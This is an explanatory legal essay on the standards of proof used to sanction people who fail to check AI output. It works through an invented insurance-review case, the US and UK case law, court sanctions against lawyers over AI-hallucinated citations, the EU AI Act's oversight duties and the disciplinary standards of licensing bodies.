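# The standard of proof for sanctioning people who fail to oversee AI

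## Sign-off on AI output and the standards of proof

Sign-off is the step at which a person approves a piece of work and takes responsibility for it. Lawyers sign court filings and officials sign decisions on benefits, and an AI system may now write the drafts of both. The reviewer is the person who checks, signs or approves the draft and answers for it afterwards. Some reviewers check closely, while others rubber-stamp the output, meaning they approve it without a real check. When a reviewer approves a flawed draft and it harms someone, an authority may want to impose a sanction on the reviewer, meaning a personal penalty such as a fine, suspension, dismissal or imprisonment.

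The authority must first establish what the reviewer did, and it will rarely know for certain. The standard of proof sets how convinced it must be of the facts before imposing a sanction. Lowering the standard leads to more wrongful sanctions, in which reviewers who took proper care are punished, while raising it leads to more missed failures, in which reviewers who did not take proper care go unpunished.

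### A reviewer who approves 200 decisions a day

Suppose a health insurer employs a doctor to review claims. An AI system reads each patient's file and drafts a decision to pay or refuse. The doctor approves 200 of these drafts in an eight-hour day, or one every 2.4 minutes without breaks. One day the system drafts a refusal to pay for a blood thinner because it has overlooked a hospital letter in the file recording a recent clot. The doctor approves the refusal, and the patient goes without the drug and has a stroke.

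The case is invented, and it will do for most of the problems in this area. Four different bodies could go after her:

- A court can order her to pay damages if the patient sues, though damages are meant as compensation and not as punishment. If she were a lawyer and the flawed draft were a court filing, the judge could also fine her directly or make her pay the other side's costs.
- A licensing body, in her case a medical board, can reprimand her, attach conditions to her licence, suspend it or take it away.
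- A prosecutor can charge her, if the place where she works has an offence that fits, and a criminal court can then fine or imprison her.
- Her employer can warn, demote or dismiss her, usually without asking a judge first.

The stroke and the missed letter show that the draft was wrong, but not that she failed to check it, since a careful reader can also overlook a letter. All four bodies therefore have to infer what happened in those 2.4 minutes. They can reach different results on the same evidence without any of them making a mistake, because they don't all apply the same standard of proof and they often ask different questions about her conduct.

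### The standards, from lowest to highest

The lowest standard that matters here is substantial evidence, which means evidence that a reasonable person could accept as adequate, even if others would disagree. American courts mostly use it to review decisions that an agency or board has already made. In the doctor's case, a judge applying it would ask whether a sensible board could have believed that she skipped the file, not whether the judge believes it. The standard is lower than "more likely than not" because the judge may uphold the board's decision while thinking it was probably wrong.

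The usual account of the three tiers above that comes from *Addington v. Texas* (1979), in which the U.S. Supreme Court decided how strong the proof must be before a state can commit someone to a mental hospital indefinitely. Frank Addington wanted the criminal standard. The Court held that the ordinary civil standard was too weak for a loss of liberty and that the Constitution did not require the criminal one, so it chose the tier in between. It also explained the purpose of each tier.

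Preponderance of the evidence means more likely than not. It governs ordinary disputes about money, where the two sides share the risk of a mistake roughly equally. In his separate opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court case *In re Winship* (1970), Justice John Marshall Harlan wrote that the decision-maker has to ask what probably happened, and can find for the party with the burden of proof only if the fact is more probable than its absence. He rejected the reading, which people sometimes adopt, that the side with more evidence wins.

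Clear and convincing evidence is the intermediate standard of proof in American law. In *Addington*, the U.S. Supreme Court gave fraud and other "quasi-criminal wrongdoing" as typical uses. The Court reasoned that defendants in such cases can lose their reputations as well as money, so some states raise the accuser's burden of proof. This reasoning applies fairly naturally to reviewers of AI output, because a finding that a doctor rubber-stamped refusals of treatment would damage her reputation in much the same way. A particular licensing body may or may not use this standard.

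Beyond reasonable doubt is the criminal standard and the highest in use. In *Winship*, a New York family court judge found that a 12-year-old boy had stolen $112 from a woman's pocketbook. New York law required only a preponderance in juvenile cases. The judge agreed with the boy's lawyer that the proof did not meet the criminal standard, but he applied the statute and sent the boy to a training school, where the state could have kept him for up to six years. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that the Constitution requires proof beyond reasonable doubt of "every fact necessary to constitute the crime". If the doctor's alleged offence requires recklessness, the prosecutor must therefore prove the recklessness to that standard, as well as the approval and the stroke.

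*Winship* is also one of the few cases on record in which the choice of standard plainly decided the result. Harlan used it to explain what the choice does. Moving from the criminal standard down to a preponderance would free fewer guilty people and convict many more innocent ones, so a legal system that picks a standard is taking a view on which error is worse. (How a threshold changes what reviewers do in the first place is a further consideration, and one that Harlan had no reason to raise.)

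Commonwealth countries such as England, Canada and Australia have two main standards of proof and no general middle tier. The civil standard is the balance of probabilities, which is equivalent to preponderance of the evidence, and the criminal standard is beyond reasonable doubt. Judges there tend to look for more cogent evidence before they accept that a grave allegation is probable, but the threshold stays at "more likely than not". An English panel that is about 65 percent sure the doctor never opened the file can find the allegation proved under the civil standard, but an equally sure American board that needs clear and convincing evidence probably cannot.

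### What percentages judges have in mind

Courts express these standards in words, and judges tend to resist translating them into numbers. For a survey published in 1982, C.M.A. McCauliff asked all the federal district and circuit judges and the justices of the Supreme Court to do so, and 195 responded. *Legal Standards By The Numbers* (2016) reported a similar survey of 124 judges, nearly all from state trial courts, conducted at training conferences between 2007 and 2012. The average certainty that each group attached to each standard was as follows.

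| Standard | McCauliff's survey | *Legal Standards By The Numbers* |
|---|---|---|
| Substantial evidence | 48.6% | not asked |
| Preponderance of the evidence | 55.3% | 54.4% |
| Clear and convincing evidence | 75.0% | 73.4% |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | 90.3% | 90.1% |

The two groups' averages are strikingly close, given how much time had passed and how differently the researchers found their judges, but individual judges' answers varied. In McCauliff's survey, 21 of the 171 judges who put a figure on reasonable doubt chose 100 percent, a certainty no trial could provide. The judges disagreed most about substantial evidence, which 74 put at 40 percent or lower and 63 at 60 percent or higher. This may be partly because substantial evidence isn't a point on the same scale. Several judges objected that a standard for reviewing someone else's decision should not be on the list.

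Lay people seem to see less difference between the standards of proof than judges do. *Legal Standards By The Numbers* describes a 1971 study by Rita Simon and Linda Mahan in which judges put preponderance at 6.1 out of 10 and reasonable doubt at 8.9, while jurors put them at 7.3 and 7.9. The same article describes a 1985 experiment in which Dorothy Kagehiro and Clark Stanton varied the instructions to students in mock criminal trials. Changing the verbal definition of the standard had no effect on verdicts, but when the definition was replaced with a figure of 51, 71 or 91 percent, higher figures led to more acquittals.

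That is reason to be cautious about assuming that a lay disciplinary panel told to find "clear and convincing evidence" will behave very differently from one told to find a preponderance. In *Addington*, the U.S. Supreme Court conceded that the effect of the standards on real decisions might be unknowable, and it defended them partly as a signal of how seriously the decision-maker should take the matter. The judges' averages are still useful for working through examples, at about 75 percent for clear and convincing evidence and about 90 percent for reasonable doubt. For preponderance, the examples use the legal definition of just over 50 percent instead of the judges' answers.

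### Standard, burden and fault

People often confuse the standard of proof with the burden of proof and the fault standard. A rule for sanctioning reviewers has to specify all three.

The side that bears the burden of proof must supply the proof or lose. In civil cases the burden generally rests on the party who sues, but Winter's *The jury and the risk of nonpersuasion* (1971) notes several issues on which the law shifts it to the other side. For example, a car's owner who is sued may have to prove that the driver had no authority to use the car.

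When records are missing, the choice of who bears the burden of proof in effect decides the case. Suppose the insurer's software doesn't record which documents a reviewer opens, nobody was watching the doctor, and she understandably remembers nothing about this file after handling 200 that day. With so little evidence, neither side can show that its account is more likely than not. The medical board therefore loses if it must prove that she did not check the file, and the doctor loses if she must prove that she did.

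The fault standard is what the accuser must prove about the person's conduct or state of mind. Negligence means that the doctor took less care than a reasonable doctor in her position would have, and gross negligence means that she fell very far short of that standard. Recklessness, as usually defined, means that she was aware of a serious risk and went ahead anyway. Bad faith involves dishonesty, such as approving refusals for a bonus when she knew they were wrong.

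Each of these can be combined with any standard of proof, and the combination matters more than either one alone. Two versions of the doctor's case illustrate this.

In the first version, there is no record of what she opened. A colleague testifies that she used to approve drafts in batches without reading the files, and she denies it. The panel thinks there is a 60 percent chance that she never looked at the file, a 10 percent chance that she skimmed it, and a 30 percent chance that she read it properly and made an excusable mistake. If not looking at all counts as gross negligence and skimming as ordinary negligence, the panel is 70 percent sure that she was at least negligent and 60 percent sure that she was grossly negligent.

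In the second version, the software logged everything. She opened the file, read most of it against the draft, and scrolled past the hospital letter. The panel is 98 percent sure that she was slightly careless, in that a reasonable doctor would have avoided the lapse, and it sees perhaps a 5 percent chance of anything worse.

A rule that punishes gross negligence proved by a preponderance would sanction the doctor in the first version, where the probability of gross negligence is 60 percent, but not in the second. A rule that punishes ordinary negligence proved beyond reasonable doubt would clear her in the first version, because a 70 percent probability of negligence is well below 90 percent, and sanction her in the second for a slip that the log put beyond dispute. Neither rule is stricter in general, because they punish different people. The second rule also has the awkward side effect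 of catching the reviewer with the better records.

Proving fault is further complicated because it involves both fact and judgement. In *Addington* the Court observed that reasonable doubt works in criminal law because it is addressed to "specific, knowable facts", and that psychiatric diagnosis is different. When a doctor is accused of failing to review a letter, a log can settle whether she opened it. But it is largely a matter of judgement whether failing to open it was a gross departure from proper practice in a job that allowed her 2.4 minutes a file, and more evidence about that afternoon may not make a panel any surer.

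### Where the EU AI Act puts the duty

The European Union's AI Act, the most prominent law to require human oversight of AI, contains little about the individual reviewer. Its oversight rules cover "high-risk" systems, which include AI used in fields such as employment, credit and education. They place duties on the organisation that develops the system (the provider) and the organisation that uses it (the deployer). The insurer would be a deployer. Whether its claims software counts as high-risk is a separate question, but we will assume that it does.

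The European Commission's text of *Article 14* mainly concerns design, and requires providers to make systems that people can oversee effectively. The provider must either build oversight measures into the system or identify measures for the deployer to put in place. The system must also allow overseers to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite signs that it is wrong. The Commission's text of *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, "as well as the necessary support". A doctor given 2.4 minutes per file could reasonably question whether her employer had provided that support.

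Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that this split fits the psychology badly. Over-reliance happens at the deployer's workplace and has organisational as well as technical causes, yet the provider has the duty to make awareness of it possible. Enforcement looks difficult too. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, reads Article 14 as a test of capability, in which the human must be able to override the system and not merely be present. A regulator can observe that the insurer appointed and trained a reviewer, but that is poor evidence that she could have stopped a bad decision.

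The penalties follow the same division. Under the Act as amended by the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), member states must set penalties for infringements by "operators". The definition that artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces covers providers, product manufacturers, deployers, authorised representatives, importers and distributors. It does not list employees who review the output. However, Laux and Ruschemeier note that a deployer can be a natural person, so a doctor in solo practice who used a high-risk system professionally could be both the deployer and the reviewer.

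These duties also do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the same amending regulation, published in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026, postponed them. Articles 14 and 26 now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include employment, credit and education, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. Systems on the market before the relevant date are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, confirms the 2027 and 2028 dates and links the delay to technical standards that the European standards bodies did not deliver on time.

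So even if its software is high-risk, Article 26 will not require the insurer to ensure that the doctor is trained and supported in her role until December 2027. Her medical board and the local prosecutor can act against her before then, because the rules they would use do not depend on the AI Act.

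## Court sanctions for filings with unchecked AI content

Judges publish their reasons, so the sanctions they impose on lawyers form the fullest public record of what happens to reviewers who fail to catch AI errors. The typical error is a hallucination, which is false content that an AI system presents as fact. In a court filing, this is usually an invented case or an invented quotation from a real case. The lawyer who signs the filing is the reviewer, even if another person or an AI system wrote the draft.

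The first well-known example in the American federal courts was *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which a brief written with ChatGPT cited seven nonexistent cases. By 18 February 2026, Damien Charlotin, a lawyer and data scientist who keeps a database of such incidents, had counted 239 by American lawyers. Chief Judge Jennifer Walker Elrod (2026) cites that figure in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions, Incorporated*, an opinion for the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. Her court had considered a rule requiring lawyers to certify that a human had checked any AI-generated text, but dropped it after many commenters objected that existing rules already required accuracy. Federal judges therefore mostly punish these filings under rules much older than ChatGPT.

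### The routes to a sanction

| Route | What it covers | Fault standard | Standard of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Rule 11 | Signed papers in civil trial courts | Unreasonable conduct if the opponent asks for sanctions; bad faith, in some courts, if the judge raises them | None named in the cases below |
| 28 U.S.C. 1927 | Lawyers who drag out a case | Unreasonable and vexatious conduct, which some courts equate with bad faith | Clear and convincing evidence in some courts |
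| Appellate Rule 38 | Frivolous appeals | No intent needed | None named in the cases below |
| Appellate Rule 46 | Discipline of lawyers who practise before an appeals court | Conduct unbecoming a member of the bar, or breach of a court rule | None named in the cases below |
| Inherent power | Abuse of the court's process | Bad faith or its equivalent | Disputed |

A lawyer who signs a civil filing certifies under Rule 11 that the filing's legal arguments rest on existing law or on a reasonable case for changing it. An opponent who wants sanctions must serve the motion on the lawyer at least 21 days before filing it with the court, so that the lawyer has time to withdraw or correct the filing. In *Elliott v. Tilton* (1995), Judge Robert Parker of the Fifth Circuit held that a court cannot grant Rule 11 sanctions to an opponent who skipped this step.

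A judge who spots the problem can act without waiting. The Second Circuit, which covers New York, treats that power as similar to contempt and allows its use only if the lawyer acted in subjective bad faith. Judge Jesse Furman (2024), in *United States of America v. Michael Cohen*, applied that test to a filing with three invented cases. Oddly, this means a careless lawyer may be safer if the judge finds the fake case than if the opponent does, although the opponent's route gives the lawyer a chance to withdraw the filing.

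Section 1927 is narrower. It reaches only lawyers who "unreasonably and vexatiously" multiply proceedings, so one bad brief may not qualify. The trial judge in *Chambers v. NASCO* declined to use it partly for this reason, as Justice Byron White recounted in the U.S. Supreme Court's 1991 opinion. Earlier in the *Fletcher* litigation, the Fifth Circuit threw out an award of about $13,000 under this statute because the false allegations had come to light early.

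Rule 38 lets an appeals court award damages and up to double costs when an appeal is frivolous. Judge John Bush (2026), in *Whiting v. City of Athens, Tenn.*, an opinion for the Sixth Circuit (which includes Tennessee and Ohio), held that even a winnable appeal is frivolous if the lawyer argues it with invented law. Intent is not required. Rule 46 covers a broader range of conduct, since "conduct unbecoming" includes misrepresenting the law to the court, and its penalties range from a fine to disbarment.

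Inherent power is a court's authority to protect its own proceedings without relying on a statute or rule. Judges use it when the written rules do not allow the penalty they want. Because this power has so few other limits, courts require bad faith, and *Elliott* requires the trial judge to find bad faith specifically.

### How sure the judge must be

Judge David Tatel made the best-known argument for a demanding standard of proof in *Shepherd v. American Broadcasting Companies Inc.* (1995). Two graphic artists had sued ABC for discrimination. The trial judge found by a preponderance of the evidence that ABC or its lawyers had altered a memorandum, and punished the company by entering judgment against it without a trial. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. reversed part of that judgment and sent the rest back. Tatel accepted that a judge might properly find that the alteration had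 probably happened, so the choice of standard could well have decided the outcome.

Tatel relied on Harlan's point in *Winship* that a standard of proof reflects a view about which error is worse. He thought wrongly denying a party its trial was worse than letting a guilty party have one. He added that most inherent-power sanctions are punishments, and that bad faith resembles the "quasi-criminal wrongdoing" for which the Court in *Addington* had said the middle standard, clear and convincing evidence, is typically used. His court therefore requires that standard for dismissals, default judgments, contempt orders, fee awards and fines. A preponderance is enough for sanctions that only repair the damage, such as treating a fact as proven against the party that tampered with the evidence of it.

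Judge Ilana Rovner (2016) rejected most of this in *Armando Ramirez v. T&H Lemont, Incorporated*. A plaintiff had offered a witness money for favourable testimony, and the trial judge dismissed his discrimination suit. Writing for the Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, Rovner reasoned that a preponderance of the evidence is the default standard in federal civil cases unless a statute or the Constitution demands more. She noted that the Supreme Court had applied it even to some claims of fraud. She also reasoned that a plaintiff whose case is dismissed loses a chance at money, just as he would by losing at trial, and that both sides run the same risk of a sanction. She acknowledged the conflict with other circuits.

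Her holding covered only dismissals and default judgments, but the Seventh Circuit later stated the rule more broadly in *Theodore Beasley v. Larry Hicks* (2022). Under that rule, a court using its inherent authority against a litigant must find the facts, "including mental state", by a preponderance of the evidence.

Rovner's argument works better for parties than for the lawyers who represent them. A lawyer accused of filing fake cases has no opponent who faces the same risk, and the accuser is often the court itself. The lawyer also risks more than money, because the licensing body may act on a finding of bad faith. Rovner relied on a Supreme Court remark that higher standards are appropriate when the government takes "unusual coercive action" against an individual. Suspending someone from practice is arguably closer to that than a $2,500 fine is, so there is a reasonable case for requiring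 more proof before a suspension, even in her circuit.

The split matters most in doubtful cases. If a judge thinks it only somewhat more likely than not that a lawyer lied about the source of fake citations, the judge can find bad faith under the Seventh Circuit's rule but not under Tatel's.

A third possibility is the criminal standard. In *Goodyear v. Haeger* (2017), the U.S. Supreme Court overturned a $2.7 million sanction for withholding evidence. The ABA Journal's *Supreme Court overturns $2.7M sanction for discovery misconduct* reports that the Court limited fee awards under a court's inherent power to the fees that the misconduct caused. The law firm Telios Law explains in a note on the case that a punitive award would need extra protections such as proof beyond reasonable doubt. *Goodyear* was about fees, so it may not apply to a flat fine paid to the court, but a lawyer could still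 cite it to argue for the criminal standard when a judge calls the fine punitive.

### Fletcher, Whiting and LNU

In the first half of 2026, three federal appeals courts explained at length why they were sanctioning lawyers over hallucinated content, but none named a standard of proof.

In *Fletcher*, Heather Hersh signed a reply brief in an appeal against sanctions imposed on a colleague for failing to investigate a client's claims. The judges listed 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misrepresentations in the brief. According to one of the fabricated quotations, a sanctions order needs "a specific finding of bad faith". Hersh replied that she had relied on publicly available versions of the cases, but the judges searched the free sites she named and could not find the quotations there. She then admitted using AI, but the judges did not believe her claim that she had used it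 only to organise her arguments and break up long paragraphs.

When the court asked Hersh how she had verified the brief's factual assertions, she described no steps, "so the court concludes that she took none". That inference is sensible, and in practice it means a lawyer must produce evidence of checking or lose the point. Elrod imposed a $2,500 sanction under Rule 46 and the court's inherent power, and wrote that a more forthcoming lawyer would probably have received a lighter sanction. She found that Hersh had "misled" and "evaded" but made no express finding of bad faith, which is in tension with what *Elliott* requires of trial judges in the same circuit. Rule 46 alone probably supports the sanction.

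The dispute in *Whiting* was more hostile. Van Irion and Russ Egli were the lawyers in a set of appeals arising from a fireworks show in Athens, Tennessee. The judges found more than two dozen fake citations and misrepresentations of fact in the briefs. They ordered the lawyers to explain who had written the briefs, whether AI was involved and how they had checked the citations. The lawyers refused and argued that the order was void because a clerk had signed it.

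Rule 38 was enough to make them pay the other side's fees and double costs, with no inquiry into intent. Bush also wanted to fine them, which meant using inherent power and finding bad faith. The Sixth Circuit has a three-part test for this:

1. The case was at least partly meritless.
2. The lawyer knew or should have known that it was.
3. The lawyer had an improper motive.

Bush had already found the appeal meritless because of the fake cases. On the second part, he reasoned that "any reasonable attorney should know" a case is meritless if its only authority is imaginary. On the third, he concluded that the lawyers had tried to use the courts to force a result the law did not allow, and he pointed to their refusal to explain the citations.

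This reasoning comes close to treating proof of negligence as proof of bad faith. "Should have known" is a negligence test, and much of the evidence of motive is the same fake citations. The reasoning also has a gap, because Bush accepted in a footnote that some genuine case law might have supported the appeal. A lawyer who cites invented authority for an arguable position is careless at best, but is not necessarily trying to win something the law forbids.

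The lawyers' defiance and history are better evidence. A trial court had suspended Irion for five years for lying to it, and the Supreme Court of Tennessee had censured Egli for lack of candor. The result would probably be the same under a clear and convincing evidence standard. But a court that applied the first part of the reasoning to a lawyer who had apologised could treat ordinary carelessness as bad faith.

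Each man had to pay $15,000 in what Bush called "punitive sanctions", an amount he chose partly because he thought smaller fines had failed to stop the problem. The clerk also sent the order to the circuit's chief judge so that the chief judge could consider discipline. Bush cited *Shepherd* for the kinds of sanction available under a court's inherent power, but did not mention the standard of proof that Tatel had attached to fines or discuss *Goodyear*.

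In the Ninth Circuit's *LNU v. Blanche* (2026), a family seeking asylum won even though their opening brief cited two cases that do not exist. Mike Singh Sethi signed the brief, which an unlicensed law graduate at his firm had drafted. No licensed lawyer had read the cases. Sethi later asked to replace them with real ones and called the originals typographical errors. At oral argument, his colleague William Rounds told the judges three times that nobody had used AI, then conceded a few minutes later that somebody might have.

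The court treated the filing and the explanations as separate violations. Sethi broke the rules on competence, diligence and citing authority by signing and submitting the filing, regardless of whether AI or a person had made the errors. He could not excuse himself by blaming a subordinate or pointing to the firm's ban on AI.

The duty of candour has a higher fault standard. The California rules that the court applied forbid *knowingly* false statements and define knowledge as actual knowledge, but they allow a court to infer it from circumstances. The judges could think of no typing error that would turn *Udo v. Garland* into "Eduardo v. Garland" with a different volume and page number, so they inferred that both lawyers knew the typo explanation was false. They were less sure that Rounds knew about the AI, but reasoned that his flat denial was false either way because he could not have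 known that nobody had used it.

Each lawyer received a $2,500 penalty and a six-month suspension from practice before that court. For two years, every lawyer at the firm must also disclose any AI use in new filings under penalty of perjury. The court sent its order to the State Bar of California, which can discipline the lawyers separately. The court said the penalties were severe because the lawyers had repeatedly lacked candour. Actual knowledge is hard to prove, so the lack of a stated standard of proof matters more here than in *Fletcher*, where failing to check was enough under Rule 46.

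Short summaries tend to lose these distinctions. *When AI Hallucinates, Federal Courts Are Drawing Differing Lines on Lawyer Sanctions* (Bobb, 2026) describes two further appeals. In *United States v. Farris*, the Sixth Circuit took away a court-appointed lawyer's fees and removed him from the case. In *Dec v. Mullin*, the Seventh Circuit only issued an admonishment. Bobb concludes that sanctions do not require intent, which is true of Rule 38 but wrong as a general statement. Three weeks before *Farris*, Bush had written in the same circuit that inherent-power sanctions require bad faith or something tantamount to it.

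### Whether a fake citation proves the violation by itself

A fake citation shows that the lawyer who signed the filing did not read the cited case, because no such case exists. The doctor who missed the hospital letter, by contrast, may have read the file with care. Since lawyers have a duty to read the cases they cite, very little remains to be proved. The Ninth Circuit quoted a California appeals court to this effect. No log or witness is needed, and even the criminal standard would be easy to meet on this point.

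The argument against is that a citation can be wrong for innocent reasons. A wrong volume number can make a real case look fake until somebody searches for it, and both Bush and the Ninth Circuit set typographical errors aside. A lawyer rearranging paragraphs can also attach a genuine quotation to the wrong case. The Ninth Circuit did not decide how it would have treated that mistake, because Sethi had not offered it as an explanation.

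Inaccurate accounts of real cases are even harder to judge, because some are difficult to tell apart from poor legal reasoning. The error alone also proves much less than an invented case would, since the lawyer may have opened and skimmed the real one. These inaccuracies are becoming a larger part of the problem. Elrod observed that hallucinations now often take the form of false quotations or statements of law attributed to real cases. The Ninth Circuit cited 2024 tests in which two specialist legal research tools hallucinated in 17 and 33 percent of their answers, counting inaccuracies as well as inventions, though those rates have probably changed since.

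The first argument is right for wholly invented cases, at least once a court has ruled out a typing error. It establishes that the lawyer did not read the case, but not why. He may have trusted a colleague, suspected a problem and preferred not to look, or known that the case was fake. Most of the dispute in these proceedings is about which of these happened and whether it matters under the route the court has chosen.

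### What the lawyer knew

In *Cohen*, Michael Cohen, once Donald Trump's lawyer, wanted an early end to his court supervision after prison. Google Bard, which he took to be a kind of search engine, gave him three helpful cases that did not exist, and he emailed them to his lawyer, David Schwartz. Schwartz believed they came from Danya Perry, a respected trial lawyer who had commented on the draft motion, and did not look them up.

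Furman called this "certainly negligent, perhaps even grossly negligent", but he believed Schwartz's account, found no bad faith and concluded that he could not impose sanctions. He also pointed out that the prosecutors who opposed the motion had not noticed anything wrong either.

Furman did name a standard of proof, which was clear and convincing evidence for inherent power. It made no difference, because a judge who believes the lawyer's explanation cannot find bad faith by a preponderance either. The fault standard saved Schwartz. Sethi had also trusted somebody else to check, and on the Ninth Circuit's approach Schwartz would have broken the rules as soon as he signed. (His penalty might still have been light, given his candour.)

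The comparison with *Mata* is closer. Peter LoDuca signed a document written by a colleague of more than 25 years and did not review the cases in it. Judge Kevin Castel found that both lawyers acted in bad faith, based on "conscious avoidance" and on false and misleading statements to the court, according to the ABA Journal's *Lawyers who 'doubled down' and defended ChatGPT's fake cases must pay $5K*. He wrote in *Mata v. Avianca* that the record "would look quite different" if the lawyers had admitted what they did soon after their opponent questioned the cases. LoDuca and Schwartz had relied on colleagues in much the same way but behaved very differently afterwards.

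A Delaware federal magistrate judge made a similar distinction in November 2026. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that the judge found three lawyers in violation of professional conduct rules over AI-generated authorities in a brief, but issued $3,000 sanctions against only two. The third was local counsel, a locally admitted lawyer who works alongside lawyers from elsewhere. He said he had received the filing at the last minute, but he took responsibility for its errors. Taking responsibility probably helped him more than the late receipt, which is a poor excuse for signing something unread.

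Courts thus judge a lawyer's state of mind at signing largely by what he does after somebody catches the error. That conduct is fair evidence of honesty, since a person who lies about where a citation came from may well have something to hide, but it is weaker evidence of care. A lawyer who never checks citations but confesses at once may receive a lighter sanction than one who checked most of them and then panicked.

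### England and Strasbourg

Under section 51 of the Senior Courts Act 1981, an English judge can make a wasted-costs order without finding bad faith. The order requires a lawyer to pay costs caused by the lawyer's improper, unreasonable or negligent conduct. The civil standard of proof applies. In *Ayinde v Haringey* (2025), Mr Justice Ritchie ordered a barrister and the law centre that had instructed her to pay £2,000 each after a filing cited five fake cases, without deciding whether AI had produced them. Wasted-costs orders are meant to compensate, so the amount depends on the costs wasted as well as on how badly the lawyer behaved.

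The European Court of Human Rights went further in November 2026 and barred a Romanian lawyer from representing applicants before it for two years. Scottish Legal News' *ECtHR bars Romanian lawyer for two years over AI-generated citations* reports that her submissions cited non-existent cases and invented paragraphs in genuine judgments. She admitted using AI and not checking all the citations sufficiently, and the judges found that she had not checked some at all. Her admission left little to prove, and the article mentions no finding of dishonesty. The judges relied on her repeated errors and the time they had spent verifying her work. They did not bar the second representative in the case.

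## Professional discipline and the licence to practise

A court can fine a lawyer or bar her from appearing before it, but a licensing body can take away her licence to practise. Licensing bodies also supervise doctors, accountants and other reviewers who never file anything in court. Most licensing bodies have an explicit rule on the standard of proof, unlike the appeals courts that sanctioned Hersh, Irion and Sethi. The rules differ by profession and place.

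### American licensing bodies

The American Bar Association's *Rule 18* (2020), a model for states to adopt, calls lawyer discipline "neither civil nor criminal" and requires clear and convincing evidence of misconduct. Most states use that standard. California's courts adopted it themselves. In *Medoff v. State Bar* (1969), quoted by the legal research company Alexi, the state's Supreme Court insisted on "clear and convincing proof to a reasonable certainty", although a local committee had thought the charges proved only by a preponderance of the evidence.

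Some states vary the standard within a single case. Under Maryland's *Rule 19-727 Judicial Hearing*, the bar must prove misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, but the lawyer can prove a defence or mitigating facts by a preponderance. The Louisiana Supreme Court's *La. R. Sup. Ct. 18* requires clear and convincing evidence for formal charges but only "sufficient evidence" for an interim suspension. A Louisiana lawyer could therefore be suspended for months on weaker proof than the final penalty would require.

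New York is the best-known exception. The New York Court of Appeals set the standard at "a fair preponderance of the evidence" in *In re Capoccia* (1983), and the state kept it when it adopted uniform disciplinary rules in 2016. Maine is another exception, and the notes to *Me. Bar. R. 14* (2015) record that the drafting committee considered the ABA's standard and rejected it.

The right standard, on which states differ, depends largely on the purpose of discipline. If the purpose is to punish the lawyer, the reasoning in *Addington* about reputations and quasi-criminal accusations supports the middle standard. If it is to protect clients, failures that go unsanctioned are more serious, because they can harm future clients who take no part in the hearing.

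Federal agencies mostly use a preponderance of the evidence because of *Steadman v. SEC* (1981). The Securities and Exchange Commission had permanently barred Charles Steadman, who managed mutual funds, from working with investment advisers or registered funds. He argued that an accusation of fraud that could bar him from his profession needed clear and convincing evidence. Justice William Brennan, writing for the U.S. Supreme Court, held that the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs formal hearings in federal agencies, had set the standard at a preponderance. Justice Lewis Powell dissented because he thought courts had traditionally demanded more proof of fraud and Congress had not clearly changed this.

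Brennan was interpreting a statute, so the decision doesn't bind state boards. It also doesn't stop a federal agency from choosing a higher standard in its own rules, as the immigration courts have done. In *Matter of Landers*, the Board of Immigration Appeals (2025) described how an official had found by clear and convincing evidence that a suspended lawyer was still drafting and filing motions.

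Medical boards also differ on the standard of proof. California and Washington require clear and convincing evidence to discipline doctors, following *Ettinger v. Board of Medical Quality Assurance* (1982) and *Nguyen v. Department of Health* (2001). New York and many other states require a preponderance of the evidence.

This could decide the case of the insurer's doctor. California and New York both treat a single act of gross negligence as misconduct, and neither generally treats a single act of ordinary negligence that way. In the version of her case without a log, the panel was 60 percent sure that she never looked at the file, which counted as gross negligence. A New York board could discipline her on that, while a California board, which needs to be roughly 75 percent sure, could not. In the version where the log showed her scrolling past the hospital letter, neither could, however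 good the evidence. (Both states do punish repeated negligence, and somebody who approves 200 files a day has plenty of chances to repeat a mistake.)

### Britain's move to the civil standard

The General Medical Council (GMC), which licenses British doctors, used the criminal standard until the end of May 2008, when its panels switched to the civil standard. The pressure to change came largely from the case of Harold Shipman, a family doctor convicted in 2000 of murdering 15 patients. Dame Janet Smith's public inquiry criticised the GMC for protecting doctors at the expense of patients. In 2006 the government's chief medical officer, Liam Donaldson, recommended the civil standard. Parliament also legislated for it across the health professions.

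Disciplinary bodies for lawyers kept the criminal standard for another decade. The Bar Standards Board, which regulates barristers in England and Wales, adopted the civil standard for conduct occurring on or after 1 April 2019. The Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal, which hears the most serious cases against solicitors, adopted it for cases brought on or after 25 November 2019.

Supporters of the change relied mainly on public protection. Under the criminal standard, a panel that thought a doctor was probably dangerous still had to let her keep practising. The rules for solicitors were also inconsistent, since their regulator already used the civil standard when it imposed small fines itself. The Law Society, which represents solicitors, opposed the change because striking someone off ends a livelihood and the regulator usually has far more money to spend on the case than the solicitor.

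The argument from public protection is strongest when past conduct predicts future danger well. A doctor who probably assaulted a patient may well do it again, but one who probably missed a single letter on a rushed afternoon is much less obviously a danger, and a board worried about her could look at the workload instead. Habitual rubber-stamping falls somewhere in between.

It is hard to tell how much the switch to a lower standard of proof changed outcomes. Complaints to the GMC roughly doubled between 2007 and 2012, so a rise in the number of doctors struck off would be weak evidence of an effect. Success rates are not much more useful, because a regulator that needs less proof can bring weaker cases, and may then win about the same share of them as before while sanctioning more people.

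The change in the standard of proof for barristers allows a better comparison. The standard depends on when the conduct took place, so for several years panels judged older conduct under the criminal standard and newer conduct under the civil standard. But there are few cases, and older conduct is harder to prove under any standard.

### Whether graver charges need stronger evidence

Commonwealth disciplinary bodies that use the civil standard still have to decide whether "more likely than not" means the same thing in a case about a late form as in one that could end a career. The leading judgments in Australia, Britain and Canada give different answers.

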